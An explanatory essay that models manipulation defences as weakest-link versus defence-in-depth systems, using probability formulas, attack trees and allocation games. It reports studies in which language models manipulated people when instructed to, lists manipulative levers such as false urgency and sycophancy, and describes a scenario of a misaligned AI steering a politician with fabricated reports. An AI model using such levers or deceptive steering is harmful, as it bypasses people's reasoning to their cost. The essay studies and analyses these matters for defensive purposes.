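# Are Human Defences Against Manipulation a Weakest-Link System or Defence in Depth?

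## What would make a mind's defences a weakest link or defence in depth?

Manipulation is influence that gets around a person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and arguments that the listener can examine. A manipulator exploits biases or misrepresents information so that the listener never properly examines it. In the same study, a language model used manipulation when instructed to.

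A common worry about persistent manipulators is that they need only one method that works, while the target has to resist every method they try. On this view a mind is like a chain, which breaks at its weakest link. Safety engineers use a different model, defence in depth, in which an attack must get through several defences in turn and fails if any of them holds. The two models can give very different odds that the same person will be manipulated, and the arithmetic behind each is short.

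### One person and one persuader

Suppose Ruth, a retired teacher, has £40,000 in a savings account. An online adviser wants her to move it into a fund that pays him a commission. He writes to her most days and does not give up. The arithmetic would be the same if the adviser were a chatbot with the same goal.

He has several levers to use on her, where a lever is one way of moving a person's belief or choice. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation by language models in long conversations, gives working definitions of some he might use. Authority faking uses an outside endorsement to make a position look beyond challenge. False urgency puts the person under time pressure, which removes the chance to reflect or cross-check. Emotional blackmail implies that refusing will hurt the person's family or another innocent party. Sycophancy uses unrealistic praise and exaggerated sympathy to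 build unearned trust.

Other lists divide the levers differently. Akbulut and colleagues tracked eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and pressure to conform. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) sorts levers into three broad groups by whether they work on emotions, social norms or attention. So the number of levers that Ruth faces depends partly on how finely they are divided, which matters for any formula that uses that number.

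A variant is one wording or version of a lever. "The fund closes on Friday" and "only three places are left" are two variants of false urgency. An attempt is one use of a lever on a target, such as the message the adviser sends on Tuesday morning.

The money moves only if Ruth reads the message, believes that the adviser is on her side, fails to check his figures, and goes through with the transfer without changing her mind overnight. Attention, distrust, checking and delay are layers, meaning defences that an attempt must get past before it succeeds. How well such layers hold in real people has to be tested by experiment, and these four serve only as an example for the arithmetic.

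Ruth may also have a rule never to move money on the advice of anyone who contacted her first. It works as well against flattery as against a forged endorsement. A defence that works against many levers at once is a common defence, and ending the conversation is the bluntest example.

### Any lever will do

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) introduced a way of drawing an attacker's options that fits the adviser's position well. The attacker's goal is the root of a tree, and the ways of reaching it are the branches. In Schneier's example, a burglar who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for it to be installed badly. Schneier calls the point where these alternatives meet an OR node, because the goal is possible if any one of them is. If each branch has a price, the price of the OR node is that of the cheapest branch.

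Strengthening the weakest defence helps only until another becomes the weakest. In one version of Schneier's tree (the prices are invented), the cheapest way for a burglar with no special equipment to open the safe is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner paid this person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because the burglar would switch to threats. Ruth would face the same problem if she took a course on spotting flattery and the adviser switched to urgency.

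A weakest-link system fails as soon as any one of its parts fails. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), a survey of games in which two sides divide limited resources among several contests, gives a formal version. A defender and an attacker each divide a budget among several vulnerable points. The defender scores 1 for matching or outspending the attacker at every point, and 0 otherwise. The attacker scores 1 for outspending the defender at any single point, and 0 otherwise. This is called a best-shot objective. The two scores always add up to 1, so whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses.

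With probabilities in place of budgets, the calculation takes three steps. Let each lever work with probability q, and let there be k levers. Assume that they are independent, meaning that the failure of one says nothing about whether the next will work. One lever fails with probability 1 − q. All k of them fail with probability (1 − q)^k. At least one therefore works with probability

1 − (1 − q)^k.

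If the adviser has 20 levers that each work 5% of the time, Ruth has a 64% chance of losing her savings. The chance passes 50% at the fourteenth lever. To keep her risk from all 20 at 5%, she would have to fall for each one only about once in 390 tries.

A chain under a steady load is as strong as its weakest link, but hers is much weaker than any of its links. Each link holds 95% of the time, but the whole chain holds only 36% of the time.

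### Every layer must fail

Schneier's trees also have AND nodes, where the attacker needs every branch. For example, a burglar can overhear a safe's combination only if the owner says it aloud and the burglar is listening. The cost of an AND node is the sum of its branches' costs, so each added requirement makes the attack more expensive.

In defence in depth, an attack succeeds only if it gets past several layers. Nuclear engineers have worked the idea out most fully. The International Atomic Energy Agency's handbook *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) describes consecutive, independent levels of protection, all of which would have to fail before people or the environment came to harm. The physical barriers, for example, are the fuel material itself, its metal cladding, the wall of the cooling system and the containment building. According to the handbook, the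 independent effectiveness of the levels is a necessary element of defence in depth, but designers can achieve independence only as far as is reasonably practicable. That limit applies even to installations planned from the ground up, and nobody planned Ruth's defences to be independent.

If n layers each fail independently with probability p, a single attempt gets past all of them with probability p^n. Even if each layer fails 30% of the time, three layers together let through only 2.7% of attempts, and five let through about one in 400.

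The layers need not be equally good. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers but nobody puts a value on one. Its general rule is to multiply the layers' separate probabilities of failure, then correct the result where the layers are not independent. Suppose that Ruth reads 80% of the adviser's messages, believes him 30% of the time, skips the checking half the time and acts on the spot 20% of the time. Then about one message in 40 succeeds. Each layer multiplies the attacker's chances by its own rate of failure. Ruth's habit of sleeping on decisions stops four in five of the messages that get that far, so it protects her much more than her attention, which stops only one in five.

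### Both structures at once

The adviser can make many attempts to manipulate Ruth and needs only one to succeed, but each attempt has to get past every layer of her defences. Successful manipulation is therefore an OR of ANDs, with the defence-in-depth formula for each attempt nested inside the weakest-link formula for all of them.

Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, derived the combination for computer networks. One attack beats all n defences with probability p^n, so it fails with probability 1 − p^n. If N attacks are independent of one another, all of them fail with probability (1 − p^n)^N. The probability L of at least one success is what remains:

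L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N.

In 2019, N in this equation stood for the number of attackers. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) uses the same equation with N as the number of attempts, which suits the case of one persistent persuader. The equation becomes the layer formula when N is 1, and the lever formula when p^n is written as q. The chance that a lever works, q, is therefore the chance that an attempt gets past every layer, rather than a basic quantity.

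The table applies the equation to layers that each fail 30% of the time.

| Layers | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | over 99% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 42% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 5% | 91% |
| 8 | 0.007% | 0.1% | 6% |

Five layers look safe against twenty attempts and hopeless against a thousand, but three more layers bring the risk from a thousand attempts back down to 6%. Lohn draws attention to this effect of adding layers. When the probabilities are small, an attacker needs roughly L/p^n attempts to reach a chance of success L, where p is each layer's failure rate and n is the number of layers. Each extra layer therefore multiplies the attempts needed by 1/p, or about 3.3 for layers that fail 30% of the time, so a few more layers can offset a very large increase in attempts. Better layers have a similar effect. Halving the failure rate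 of each of the five, from 30% to 15%, reduces the chance that any of a thousand attempts succeeds to about 7%.

This is good news for the manager of a computer network, who can buy another filter. It is less clearly good news for Ruth, because the adviser can raise N by writing another message and she has no equally simple way to raise n. The equation shows how much each side gains from changing its own number, but not how hard that change is to make.

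The nesting can also run the other way, with a single layer having several ways to fail. Ruth may skip the checking because she is tired, because the figures look official or because the adviser has sent her a fake website to check them on. If there are five such ways, each with a 7% chance, the layer fails about 30% of the time. Paarporn and Marden describe similar mixed structures in networks, where a defender needs one route that is secure from end to end. An attacker has to cut every route, but one cut is enough to break each route. So "weakest link" and "defence in depth" may both correctly describe the same system at different levels of detail.

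### Two meanings of independence

Both formulas assume independence, but of different things, and the two assumptions favour opposite sides. Independent levers help the attacker because each added lever is another chance to succeed, while independent layers help the defender because the attacker has to get past every layer added.

Lohn's 2019 paper handles the two separately. For layers, it multiplies p^n, the chance that all n layers fail, by f^(n−1), where f is greater than 1 when defences tend to fail together. If Ruth's five layers each fail 30% of the time and f is 2, then once one layer has failed, the next fails 60% of the time. A single attempt then succeeds 3.9% of the time instead of 0.24%, and the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds rises from 5% to about 55%. At the extreme, where every layer fails whenever the first one does, five layers protect no better than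 one.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one condition disables several layers of defence at once. Misplaced trust could cause one in Ruth's defences. If she thinks of the adviser as a friend, she reads whatever he sends, sees no need to check it and would feel rude asking for time. Exhaustion might have a similar effect.

The corresponding factor for attackers is g, which is greater than 1 when one attacker's failure makes the next one's failure more likely. The full equation is L = 1 − g^(N−1) × (1 − f^(n−1) × p^n)^N. The figure of 64% for twenty levers that each work 5% of the time assumes that the levers are independent. If each further lever works only 2% of the time after one failure, the adviser's overall chance drops to 35%. If the levers all work or all fail together, nineteen of the twenty add nothing and the chance drops to 5%.

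The 2019 paper finds that similarity among attackers is the stronger of the two effects, and describes this as reassuring because hackers form close communities and are likely to resemble one another. That ranking depends on the values chosen for f and g, so it cannot be assumed to hold for a mind, but similarity among attacks still matters there. Lohn notes in 2025 that when an attacker repeats a technique, defences that held the first time will typically hold every time, which is why attacks by large numbers of identical programs tend either all to fail or all to succeed. N should therefore count only attempts that really differ. Ten wordings of "the fund closes on Friday" may add much less to N than ten independent attempts.

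Common defences also affect how much repeated attempts help. Suppose that Ruth has only three layers, which a thousand attempts would almost certainly defeat, but that she also has her rule about strangers and an 80% chance of keeping to it for good. The adviser's chances can then never exceed 20%, however often he writes. Now suppose that she reconsiders the rule with every message and keeps to it 80% of the time. The rule is just as reliable on any one day, but the adviser gets a new chance at it with each message. It has become an ordinary fourth layer, and the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is more than 99%.

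Trust can produce both kinds of dependence in the same person. While Ruth distrusts the adviser, all his levers are likely to fail together, which is good for her, but once she trusts him, her layers of defence are likely to fail together. An average over many people would hide this. If one person in twenty trusts the adviser completely and the other nineteen don't trust him at all, each lever works on 5% of people, and so do all twenty combined, but the person who trusts him has no working defence.

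### Illustrations, not measurements

The percentages given for Ruth illustrate how the formulas behave and are not measurements of people. Some evidence suggests that real conversations do not follow the simplest version of the formulas.

If each manipulative cue had an independent, fixed probability of working, more cues should mean more success. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 participants, most of whom talked with a persuading AI model for at least five turns while the rest read static information cards. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative cue when it was instructed to manipulate, against 8.8% when it was only given a hidden goal. Both versions moved people more than the cards did, but the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant. The results on money and health were less uniform,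 and the instructions to manipulate raised some measures of success there. Because the model also made ordinary arguments, and the outcome measures counted any change of mind, the results don't show how much a single cue contributes. They are still evidence against treating the number of cues in a conversation as the k in the formula.

Shen and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They recorded 1,035 conversations in which people asked an AI model for everyday advice, and measured belief on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. They ran automated detectors of manipulative tactics on the transcripts, and the results had almost no correlation with how much people's beliefs changed. One general rating of persuasiveness had a slightly higher correlation, at 0.14.

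The formulas also treat success as something that either happens or does not, which suits a bank transfer, but in their data beliefs moved by degrees. The typical net change was close to zero, while the average size of a change, in either direction, was about 16 points. To apply the formulas to beliefs, someone has to decide how large a shift counts as a success, and q depends on that decision.

### Which structure dominates

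A mind can have both structures, so it is more useful to ask which one dominates in a given situation. Judging by the arithmetic, that depends on four conditions.

Independence comes first, both among the adviser's levers and among Ruth's layers of defence. Ruth is best protected when resisting one lever goes with resisting the rest and her layers fail for separate reasons. If her resistance to one lever is unrelated to her resistance to the others, and the same cause can make her layers fail together, the adviser has his best chance.

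The ease of testing also matters. The right-hand column of the table is relevant only if the adviser can make a thousand attempts that differ from one another. If he can easily test variants, perhaps on other people before he writes to Ruth, he can also discard the weak ones, so his attempts are no longer random draws. The basic equation doesn't account for this selection, though Lohn has a separate model of attackers who learn from their failures.

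A failed attempt may also work against the adviser. The equation gives the twentieth attempt the same chance of success as the first, as if the earlier nineteen had no effect on Ruth. If each clumsy message instead raises her suspicion (her expectation of being manipulated), p falls as N rises, and one bad enough failure may end the conversation. Lohn's papers describe a comparable strategy for networks, in which no single defence has to hold so long as together they delay the intruder until someone notices.

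Finally, it matters how many times the adviser has to succeed. If he needs only one £40,000 transfer that Ruth cannot reverse, this is a pure best-shot case. If he needs her to agree on five separate occasions, and each time has the same 64% chance he had with twenty independent levers, he gets all five agreements only about 11% of the time. Between those occasions, she can also get feedback from outside the conversation on whether he was right, such as the fund's first quarterly statement, provided that he does not write it himself.

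## Who argues that one flaw is enough, and what does the argument assume?

Computer-security practitioners have long repeated the maxim that a defender can lose everything to a hacker through a single flaw, though some now reject it. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people want, have applied similar reasoning to human minds. Both versions of the argument apply to Ruth and her adviser with few changes.

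### Strategies that people cannot copy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) asked whether people with aligned AI could keep pace with an unaligned AI. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that wins them a similar amount of influence. For example, if the AI can get rich by trading, people can have their own AI trade for them. The name comes from a proof that the second player in certain symmetrical games cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

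Two of the ways Christiano thought the assumption might fail concern persuasion. In point 5, "Persuasion as fragility", he treats people's openness to persuasion as a weakness that others can attack. In point 6, "Asymmetric persuasion", he considers persuasion that serves one side better than the other. An unaligned AI could search by brute force for a convincing argument, sound or not. People who want to reach the right conclusions gain little from the same search, since an argument selected only for its power to convince them may lead them to any conclusion.

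Christiano credits point 6 to Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography. Dai starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs that make an otherwise reliable machine-learning system go badly wrong. He sees no reason to expect human values to be free of them. He suspects that people behave sensibly only within a small, ill-defined region of possible inputs, and that wrong but extremely persuasive arguments lie outside it. He suggests that human manipulators have already found some examples, such as Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults.

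Dai also thinks that manipulation is easier to optimise for than protection. A manipulator can check whether the target has accepted the new values or started acting in the manipulator's interest. Someone training an AI to protect the target has no comparable test, because it is unclear how to tell manipulation from useful information or discussion. Ruth's adviser knows he has succeeded when the £40,000 arrives, but no similar event would show whether a program screening her messages had blocked the right ones.

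In the comments on Christiano's post, Dai adds that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that corrects them, especially if unaligned AIs exploit those mistakes. One such mistake is failing to understand a complex or subtle strategy, which people then cannot copy. He is concerned with lasting changes to what people value, which may take much more than one well-chosen message.

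### The security maxim and the password

Bianco (2022) gives a blunter, security version of the argument in *Five Lies & a Truth*, "Attackers only have to be right once; defenders have to be right every time", and then spends the rest of his talk arguing against it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* defends a form of the argument and attributes the attacker's advantage to the structure of the problem rather than to faults in the defender's tools or staff. But it accepts that defenders may eventually gain the advantage if they add security boundaries and use AI to reduce the number of vulnerabilities.

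The maxim often refers to many targets rather than one. Richard Bejtlich's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009) sets out, and then answers, a version in which the intruder needs to exploit only one of the victims to compromise the whole organisation. That version fits an adviser who writes to a thousand retired teachers, but not Ruth's adviser, who wants her savings in particular.

The mathematician Vincent Ginis and Sam Klein, a co-founder of the organisation Public AI, applied the comparison to human minds in a 2026 newspaper article. They describe clickbait, scams and large-scale A/B testing (showing different people different versions of a message and keeping the one that works best) as brute-force attacks on the human mind. In their view, these methods resemble trying one password after another, because trial and error across a population finds what works without any deep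 understanding of how people think. They expect newer systems to predict which messages will work, on whom and when. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos became good at finding software flaws through general improvements rather than specific training, and Ginis and Klein expect skill at influencing people to develop the same way.

They put two limits on the comparison, and both make a mind harder to defend than a computer. First, human cognition has no intended function, unlike software, so it is much harder to distinguish exploitation from legitimate persuasion. The victims are also often the last to realise what has happened. Second, people invest in defence only when they can detect harm, and human attention has no owner who will pay to protect it, whereas software does.

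A/B testing also differs from password cracking in that it spreads its guesses over many people instead of making them all against one account. It can therefore find a message that works on 2% of recipients without finding one that works on Ruth.

### Five premises

None of these sources sets out the whole argument that a persistent manipulator will eventually win. Rebuilt from its parts, it needs five premises:

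1. A working lever exists: at least one lever, in some variant, would succeed with this target.
2. The attacker can find it with the time and information available.
3. Failed attempts cost the attacker little, so the search can continue.
4. No defence covers many levers, so the target has to resist them one at a time.
5. One success is decisive.

Dai supplies the first two premises and part of the fourth. The maxim supplies the fifth and assumes most of the others. Mass testing is the strongest case for the third, since someone who sends a message to a million people loses almost nothing when it fails with one of them, and that failure does not warn the next.

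A large number of levers is a reason to believe premise 1 only if the levers are independent, meaning that they do not tend to fail together.

### Is there a lever, and can anyone find it?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes the broadest case against the first premise in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that people are not naturally gullible. If listening had regularly harmed people, they would have evolved to stop, so communication could last only if they could tell good information from bad. He calls this ability open vigilance. People compare a claim with what they already believe, assess the reasons for it, and judge whether the speaker is competent and means them well. Mercier finds that propaganda, political campaigns and advertising mostly fail to move people against their existing views.

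Mercier also rejects the idea that people accept whatever they hear when their more sophisticated checks stop working. He argues that they fall back on older, more conservative habits and reject more. If so, an exhausted Ruth would be harder to persuade, and exhaustion would not be the common-cause failure it might seem. Mercier does not claim that nobody is ever fooled, and even if people generally resist persuasion, a rare technique could still work on them.

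A commenter on *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI* argues that people have presumably evolved some resistance to deceivers of roughly human ability, so any method that works spectacularly well on them probably takes superhuman ability to use. The commenter is unsure how much this resistance would help against something much cleverer, or how long humans have had language complex enough for an arms race between deception and resistance.

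Others have replied to Dai that people can catch a mistaken quick judgement by reasoning explicitly. Dai agrees that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but points out that both can err in the same direction, as when people reason towards what they want to believe, and that someone can trust one so much that it overrides the other. In the terms used for Ruth, he doubts that the two layers are independent. He thinks the check may often be good enough against human manipulators but is unlikely to hold against a much more powerful search.

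Even if an exploitable flaw exists, the attacker still has to find it. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats persuasion through information as a mathematical problem and proves that finding a persuasive message is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. It is easy to adopt such a message once someone else has supplied it. The result partly supports both views, because the search may take a great deal of computation but the target may have little trouble accepting the resulting message.

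The search is also harder to run on a person than on a machine. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* notes that someone who steals a copy of an AI can use huge amounts of computing power to experiment on it until they find the exact sequence of inputs most likely to make it do what they want. Nobody can copy Ruth, and although the adviser can practise on other people, experiments would be needed to show how much that tells him about her.

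Security practitioners dispute this premise for hackers too. In *C2*, a message to a security mailing list, Dan Guido (2014) argues that attackers have limited resources and cannot invest equally in every opening. They choose the methods that work in the most situations, which gives defenders some idea of what to expect. *Defender's Advantage* quotes Bianco's remark that attackers usually have imperfect knowledge of their target's environment. Ginis and Klein expect AI to close this gap with systems that map each person's vulnerabilities from their social media activity.

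### What a failed attempt costs

Bejtlich answers the maxim by arguing that the intruder has a dilemma too, because defenders need to detect only one sign of an intruder to begin responding. An intruder who spreads to other computers leaves more signs and so is more likely to be noticed. Bianco makes the same point about time. An attack happens in phases, and the attacker has to evade detection in all of them.

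This is the weakest-link formula with the sides exchanged. If defenders have an independent 5% chance of noticing each of twenty steps, they have a 64% chance of noticing at least one, the same chance of success that twenty levers gave Ruth's adviser. He may also need many steps, since he has to introduce himself, build trust, produce figures, explain why Ruth has never heard of the fund, and then hurry her. If he slips at any stage, she may doubt everything he has already told her.

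So the reply denies premise 3, provided somebody notices the slip. Bejtlich says detection depends on how much the defenders can see, which is often outside a security team's control because the team does not own the computers. Ginis and Klein think this condition often fails for minds. They write that cyberattacks eventually become visible, but attacks on cognition often do not, even in hindsight, because people whose beliefs have shifted tend to come up with a justification afterwards.

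*Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), a follow-up on Bejtlich's blog, accepts that intruders are also harder to detect when they stay for less time and take less data, but counts the shorter stay and smaller theft as good for the defence. That reasoning suits a company whose intruder leaves early with a few files better than it suits Ruth, since a single transfer takes minutes and could empty the account.

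Other people can also make failure expensive. Christiano has suggested that those who want someone's attention might have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm. A manipulator would then lose money even if the target recognised attempts only afterwards, or only some of the time.

### One defence for many levers

Premise 4 is debated because people disagree about whether defenders need the same abilities as attackers. According to *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a defensive AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the misaligned AI it defends against, because both have to understand the same system and search it for vulnerabilities. The post also gives a reason to doubt this. Although a defender has to show that there are no vulnerabilities, while an attacker has to show only that one exists, the defender can rule them out without examining each one. Programmers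 can prove mathematically that software is free of whole categories of flaw, which takes very different skills from hacking. Ruth's rule about strangers is a simpler equivalent, because it would stop a kind of flattery she has never met.

Christiano and Dai have argued over whether an AI that screened messages could be a common defence of this kind. Christiano thinks recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. If an attacker can predict that a message will lead Ruth into error, an equally capable defender can predict this too and warn her. Dai asks how this would work against a long, apparently normal conversation about ethics that an AI has steered throughout towards one conclusion.

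Suppose the adviser drafts ten emails, each of which an honest adviser might have written, and always sends the one that makes the fund look best. Christiano answers that the defender would eventually notice that the errors kept pushing in the same direction. But he acknowledges that the defender, who sees only one of the ten drafts, may be unable to tell whether Ruth is warming to the fund because of the selection or because the fund is good. He thinks this can happen only when the right answer depends on things that other people know but the target and her AI do not.

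*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* questions whether people could sustain the crudest common defence, which is to distrust the speaker. The post argues that a capable AI, unlike a salesman, would give so much good advice that trusting it would be in people's interest, and anyone who treated it with suspicion would fall behind those who trusted it. The AI would then present a false claim in the same helpful form as hundreds of true ones.

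### Whether one success is enough

Bianco objects that the maxim describes only the point of entry, which is a small part of an attack. Breaking in gives the intruder a foothold, and the damage depends on what he does next. In the same way, Ruth may believe the adviser on Monday and still not have moved her money by Friday.

The imagined case in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* also requires the AI to succeed more than once. An AI wants a politician to believe that a trusted adviser is secretly undermining them. Over a month it makes the accusation, fabricates a think-tank report, amplifies angry emails from constituents and, when the politician asks for the other side, supplies the weakest counterarguments available. A defender following Bianco would count each of these steps as a chance to catch the AI, but in the post's scenario the politician would take them as corroboration.

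Experiments are needed to determine how long the effects of a successful manipulation last. Premise 5 is most plausible for an irreversible transfer and for the changes in values that worry Dai, since a person whose values have changed may not want the old ones back.

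## When does an attacker who needs one success win in formal models?

The formulas used so far give each lever and each layer a fixed chance, however hard either side tries. In game theory, both sides choose how much effort to spend and where. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) analyses a conflict on several fronts in which the defender has to hold all of them and the attacker has to win only one. In its model, multiple fronts put the defender at a considerable disadvantage. With many fronts, the defender's payoff is zero even when defending is easier than attacking at each one, and defenders sometimes surrender without making any effort.

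*The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) restates the model. Each side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the two sides' total spending there, so a defender who spends three times as much as the attacker wins that front three times in four. The defender's payoff is the value of what it keeps minus what it spends. The paper shows that, with n fronts, if success is worth less to the defender than n − 1 times what it is worth to the attacker, the defender's average payoff is zero and it sometimes spends nothing at all.

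Suppose Ruth's £40,000 is worth twenty times as much to her as the adviser's £2,000 commission is to him. If each lever is a front, she gains from defending only when he has 20 levers or fewer. Against 41, she does best to defend against all of them half the time and none of them the other half, and on average the losses she prevents only offset her effort.

This model fits Ruth badly in one respect. A defender who does nothing in the model loses, but Ruth would keep her money if she ignored the adviser completely, without even reading his messages. Giving up is dangerous for her if she keeps reading them but stops checking them.

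### Unused levers still help the attacker

In the budget contest that Paarporn and Marden describe, by contrast, whoever spends more at a target wins it outright. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, restate its solution before extending it. The defender has a budget X, the attacker has a budget Y, there are n targets, and neither side sees how the other has divided its budget. The result depends on a single number, α = nY/X. When both sides play as well as they can, the defender holds every target with probability

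1 − α/2 if α is at most 1, and 1/(2α) if α is greater than 1.

The ratio α can be written as Y divided by X/n, which is the attacker's whole budget divided by the defender's share for a single target. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so she has to spread X over all n targets, but the attacker can spend all of Y on one.

The table shows what happens to a defender whose attacker has only a tenth of her budget.

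| Levers to defend against | α | Chance that the defender holds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 10 | 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 2 | 25% |
| 50 | 5 | 10% |

With ten levers, Ruth's share for each one equals the adviser's whole budget, and each of them wins half the time. With five, her share is twice his budget. His best reply is to not attack half the time so that he can spend double when he does. He then wins half of his attacks, or a quarter of the time overall. With fifty levers, Ruth can match him only by leaving everything undefended four times out of five and saving her effort for the fifth, when she wins half the time.

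In the weakest-link formula, extra levers help the adviser because he tries them. In this contest he may use only one, but the others still help him because Ruth has to guard against them.

Kovenock and Roberson (2010) proved in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* that in a closely related contest, where effort costs money instead of coming out of a fixed budget, the attacker never does better by striking several such targets at once. A defender who plays well raises and lowers her guard at every target together. If the adviser's strongest push fails against such a defender, a weaker push elsewhere would fail too, so adding one would only cost him money. This is the game-theory counterpart of levers that all work or all fail together. Ruth gets this protection without spending more on average, because the total cost of her defences doesn't depend on whether they rise and fall together.

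The same model can also represent defence in depth. Kovenock and Roberson include groups of targets that the attacker must beat in full, like the layers of defence behind one lever. If beating one target is enough for the attacker to win, that target adds 1 to a measure of the defender's exposure, but a group of n redundant targets adds only 1/n. Ruth's exposure is 20 if each of the adviser's 20 levers has to get past one layer, and 5 if each has to get past four. If her savings are worth twenty times as much to her as his commission is to him, the extra layers raise her chance of holding out from 50% to 87.5%. He also attacks only one time in four, instead of every time.

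That is a smaller benefit than the layer formula gives, where four layers that each fail 30% of the time let through fewer than one attempt in a hundred. The formula assumes every layer is always in place, but in the contest the defender must spend resources on each layer she uses. Her best plan is to guard at most one layer in each group, chosen at random, which forces the attacker to spend resources on all of them. Checking the adviser's figures takes Ruth an evening, so that layer is closer to the contest, while sleeping on a decision takes almost no effort and is closer to the formula.

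Two other assumptions of the budget contest are hard to apply to Ruth. The contest is based on the General Lotto game, which requires players to keep within their budgets only on average. Paarporn and Marden explain that this makes the game much easier to solve, but Ruth can't save four days' attention and use it all on the fifth. The contest also assumes that each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. This may understate her chances, since she can read a message before deciding how hard to think about it. If she recognised which lever the adviser was using, she could put all her effort into resisting it, and the number of levers he had left unused would no longer matter. A lever she failed to recognise would still get only the effort she gives to messages in general.

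### A defence that does not have to be divided

Many defences work against more than one kind of attack, and Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn extend the contest to include them. The defender has several types of resource, and a grid of weights shows how effective each one is against each type of attack. A weight of 0.8 means that ten units of the resource count as eight against that attack. The attacker has a separate budget for every type of attack. The defender succeeds if her weighted total against each type is at least as large as the amount the attacker allocates to it.

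In this version, α is the attacker's budget for each type of attack divided by the defender's effective strength against that type, summed over all types. The defender divides her resources to make α as small as possible, and the two formulas for her chance of holding then apply as before. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn prove this for two types of attack, where the defender has one specialised and one flexible resource. For larger numbers they prove only upper and lower limits on the defender's chance, but in a computed example with five types the two limits differed by less than 0.00000003.

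In their numerical example the attacker has 3 units for one type of attack and 1 for the other, taken here to be flattery and false urgency. Ruth, the defender, has 2 units of effort that work only against flattery and 8 units of general effort (the 2 and the 8 are invented). If the general effort works only against urgency, α is 3/2 + 1/8, or about 1.6, and she holds 31% of the time. If it also works against flattery, at the 80% effectiveness used in the paper, she should shift a little over half of it to flattery. α then drops to 0.82 and she holds 59% of the time. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn found that flexibility helps most when specialised resources are scarce.

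Flexible effort still has to be divided. If Ruth spends an hour checking a deadline, she can't spend that hour asking why a stranger admires her so much. Her rule about strangers doesn't have to be divided, because applying it to flattery doesn't leave less of it for urgency. A common defence like this reduces n to 1 in the original contest. If the adviser has a tenth of her budget, α is 0.1 and she resists the adviser 95% of the time.

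This limiting case is an illustration, not a result from the paper, but it shows how much depends on whether a defence is divided. Against fifty levers, Ruth's chance rises from 10% to 95% with no increase in her total effort, and it would also be 95% against five hundred.

The rule then becomes the only target, and the adviser can put all his effort into getting around it. He might arrange for someone from her book club to introduce him, so that technically he did not contact her first. A common defence protects Ruth against an adviser with many methods, but not against one who is much better at persuasion than she is at resisting it. If he could match her effort, she would hold out only half the time, and if he could put in five times as much, she would hold out 10% of the time, the same as with fifty levers and no rule.

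### What students did with four boxes

Kovenock and colleagues tested the two kinds of contest with 96 undergraduates at Purdue University. An attacker and a defender each put tokens on four boxes without seeing the other's choice. The defender won a prize of 200 for keeping all four boxes, and the attacker won either 40 or 80 for taking at least one. Half the students played by a lottery rule, in which a player's chance of winning each box was proportional to the tokens they put on it. The other half played by an auction rule, in which the player who put more tokens on a box won it. Under both rules, players lost all the tokens they placed, even on boxes they didn't win. Each student played 20 rounds with each size of attacker's prize, changing roles halfway through and facing a randomly chosen opponent every round.

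| Rule and attacker's prize | Attacker wins: predicted | Attacker wins: actual | Attackers who struck at most one box | Defenders who covered all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 | 52% | 51% | 54% | 92% |
| Lottery, 80 | 74% | 68% | 51% | 84% |
| Auction, 40 | 40% | 33% | 89% | 87% |
| Auction, 80 | 69% | 68% | 81% | 62% |

The theory predicted attackers' win rates to within about seven percentage points. The first row shows how large the structural advantage can be. Attackers there won about half the time, even though their prize was a fifth of the defender's and they spent less than a quarter as much on each box (4.4 tokens on average, against 19.4).

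Defenders also gave up roughly as often as the model predicted. Under the auction rule with the larger prize for the attacker, the model predicted that defenders would leave every box empty 37.5% of the time, and the students did so 30% of the time. Under the lottery rule with the same prize, the predicted rate was 17% and the actual rate was 12%.

The theory did worse at predicting where attackers would strike. Under the lottery rule, attackers should have spread their tokens over all four boxes, because the first few tokens on a box raise the chance of winning it by more than later ones do. They did this only 24% of the time with the smaller prize and 32% with the larger one, and more than half the time they struck one box or none. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people find it natural to concentrate on the number of targets they need, which was one.

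It is less clear whether this habit reduced the attackers' earnings. Among attackers who had not drastically overspent, those who struck all four boxes earned more than those who struck one (6.7 against 3.8 with the smaller prize). With everyone included, the gap nearly disappeared with the smaller prize (3.1 against 2.8) and slightly reversed with the larger one. Both sides spent more than the theory predicts in every condition, as people usually do in experiments of this kind.

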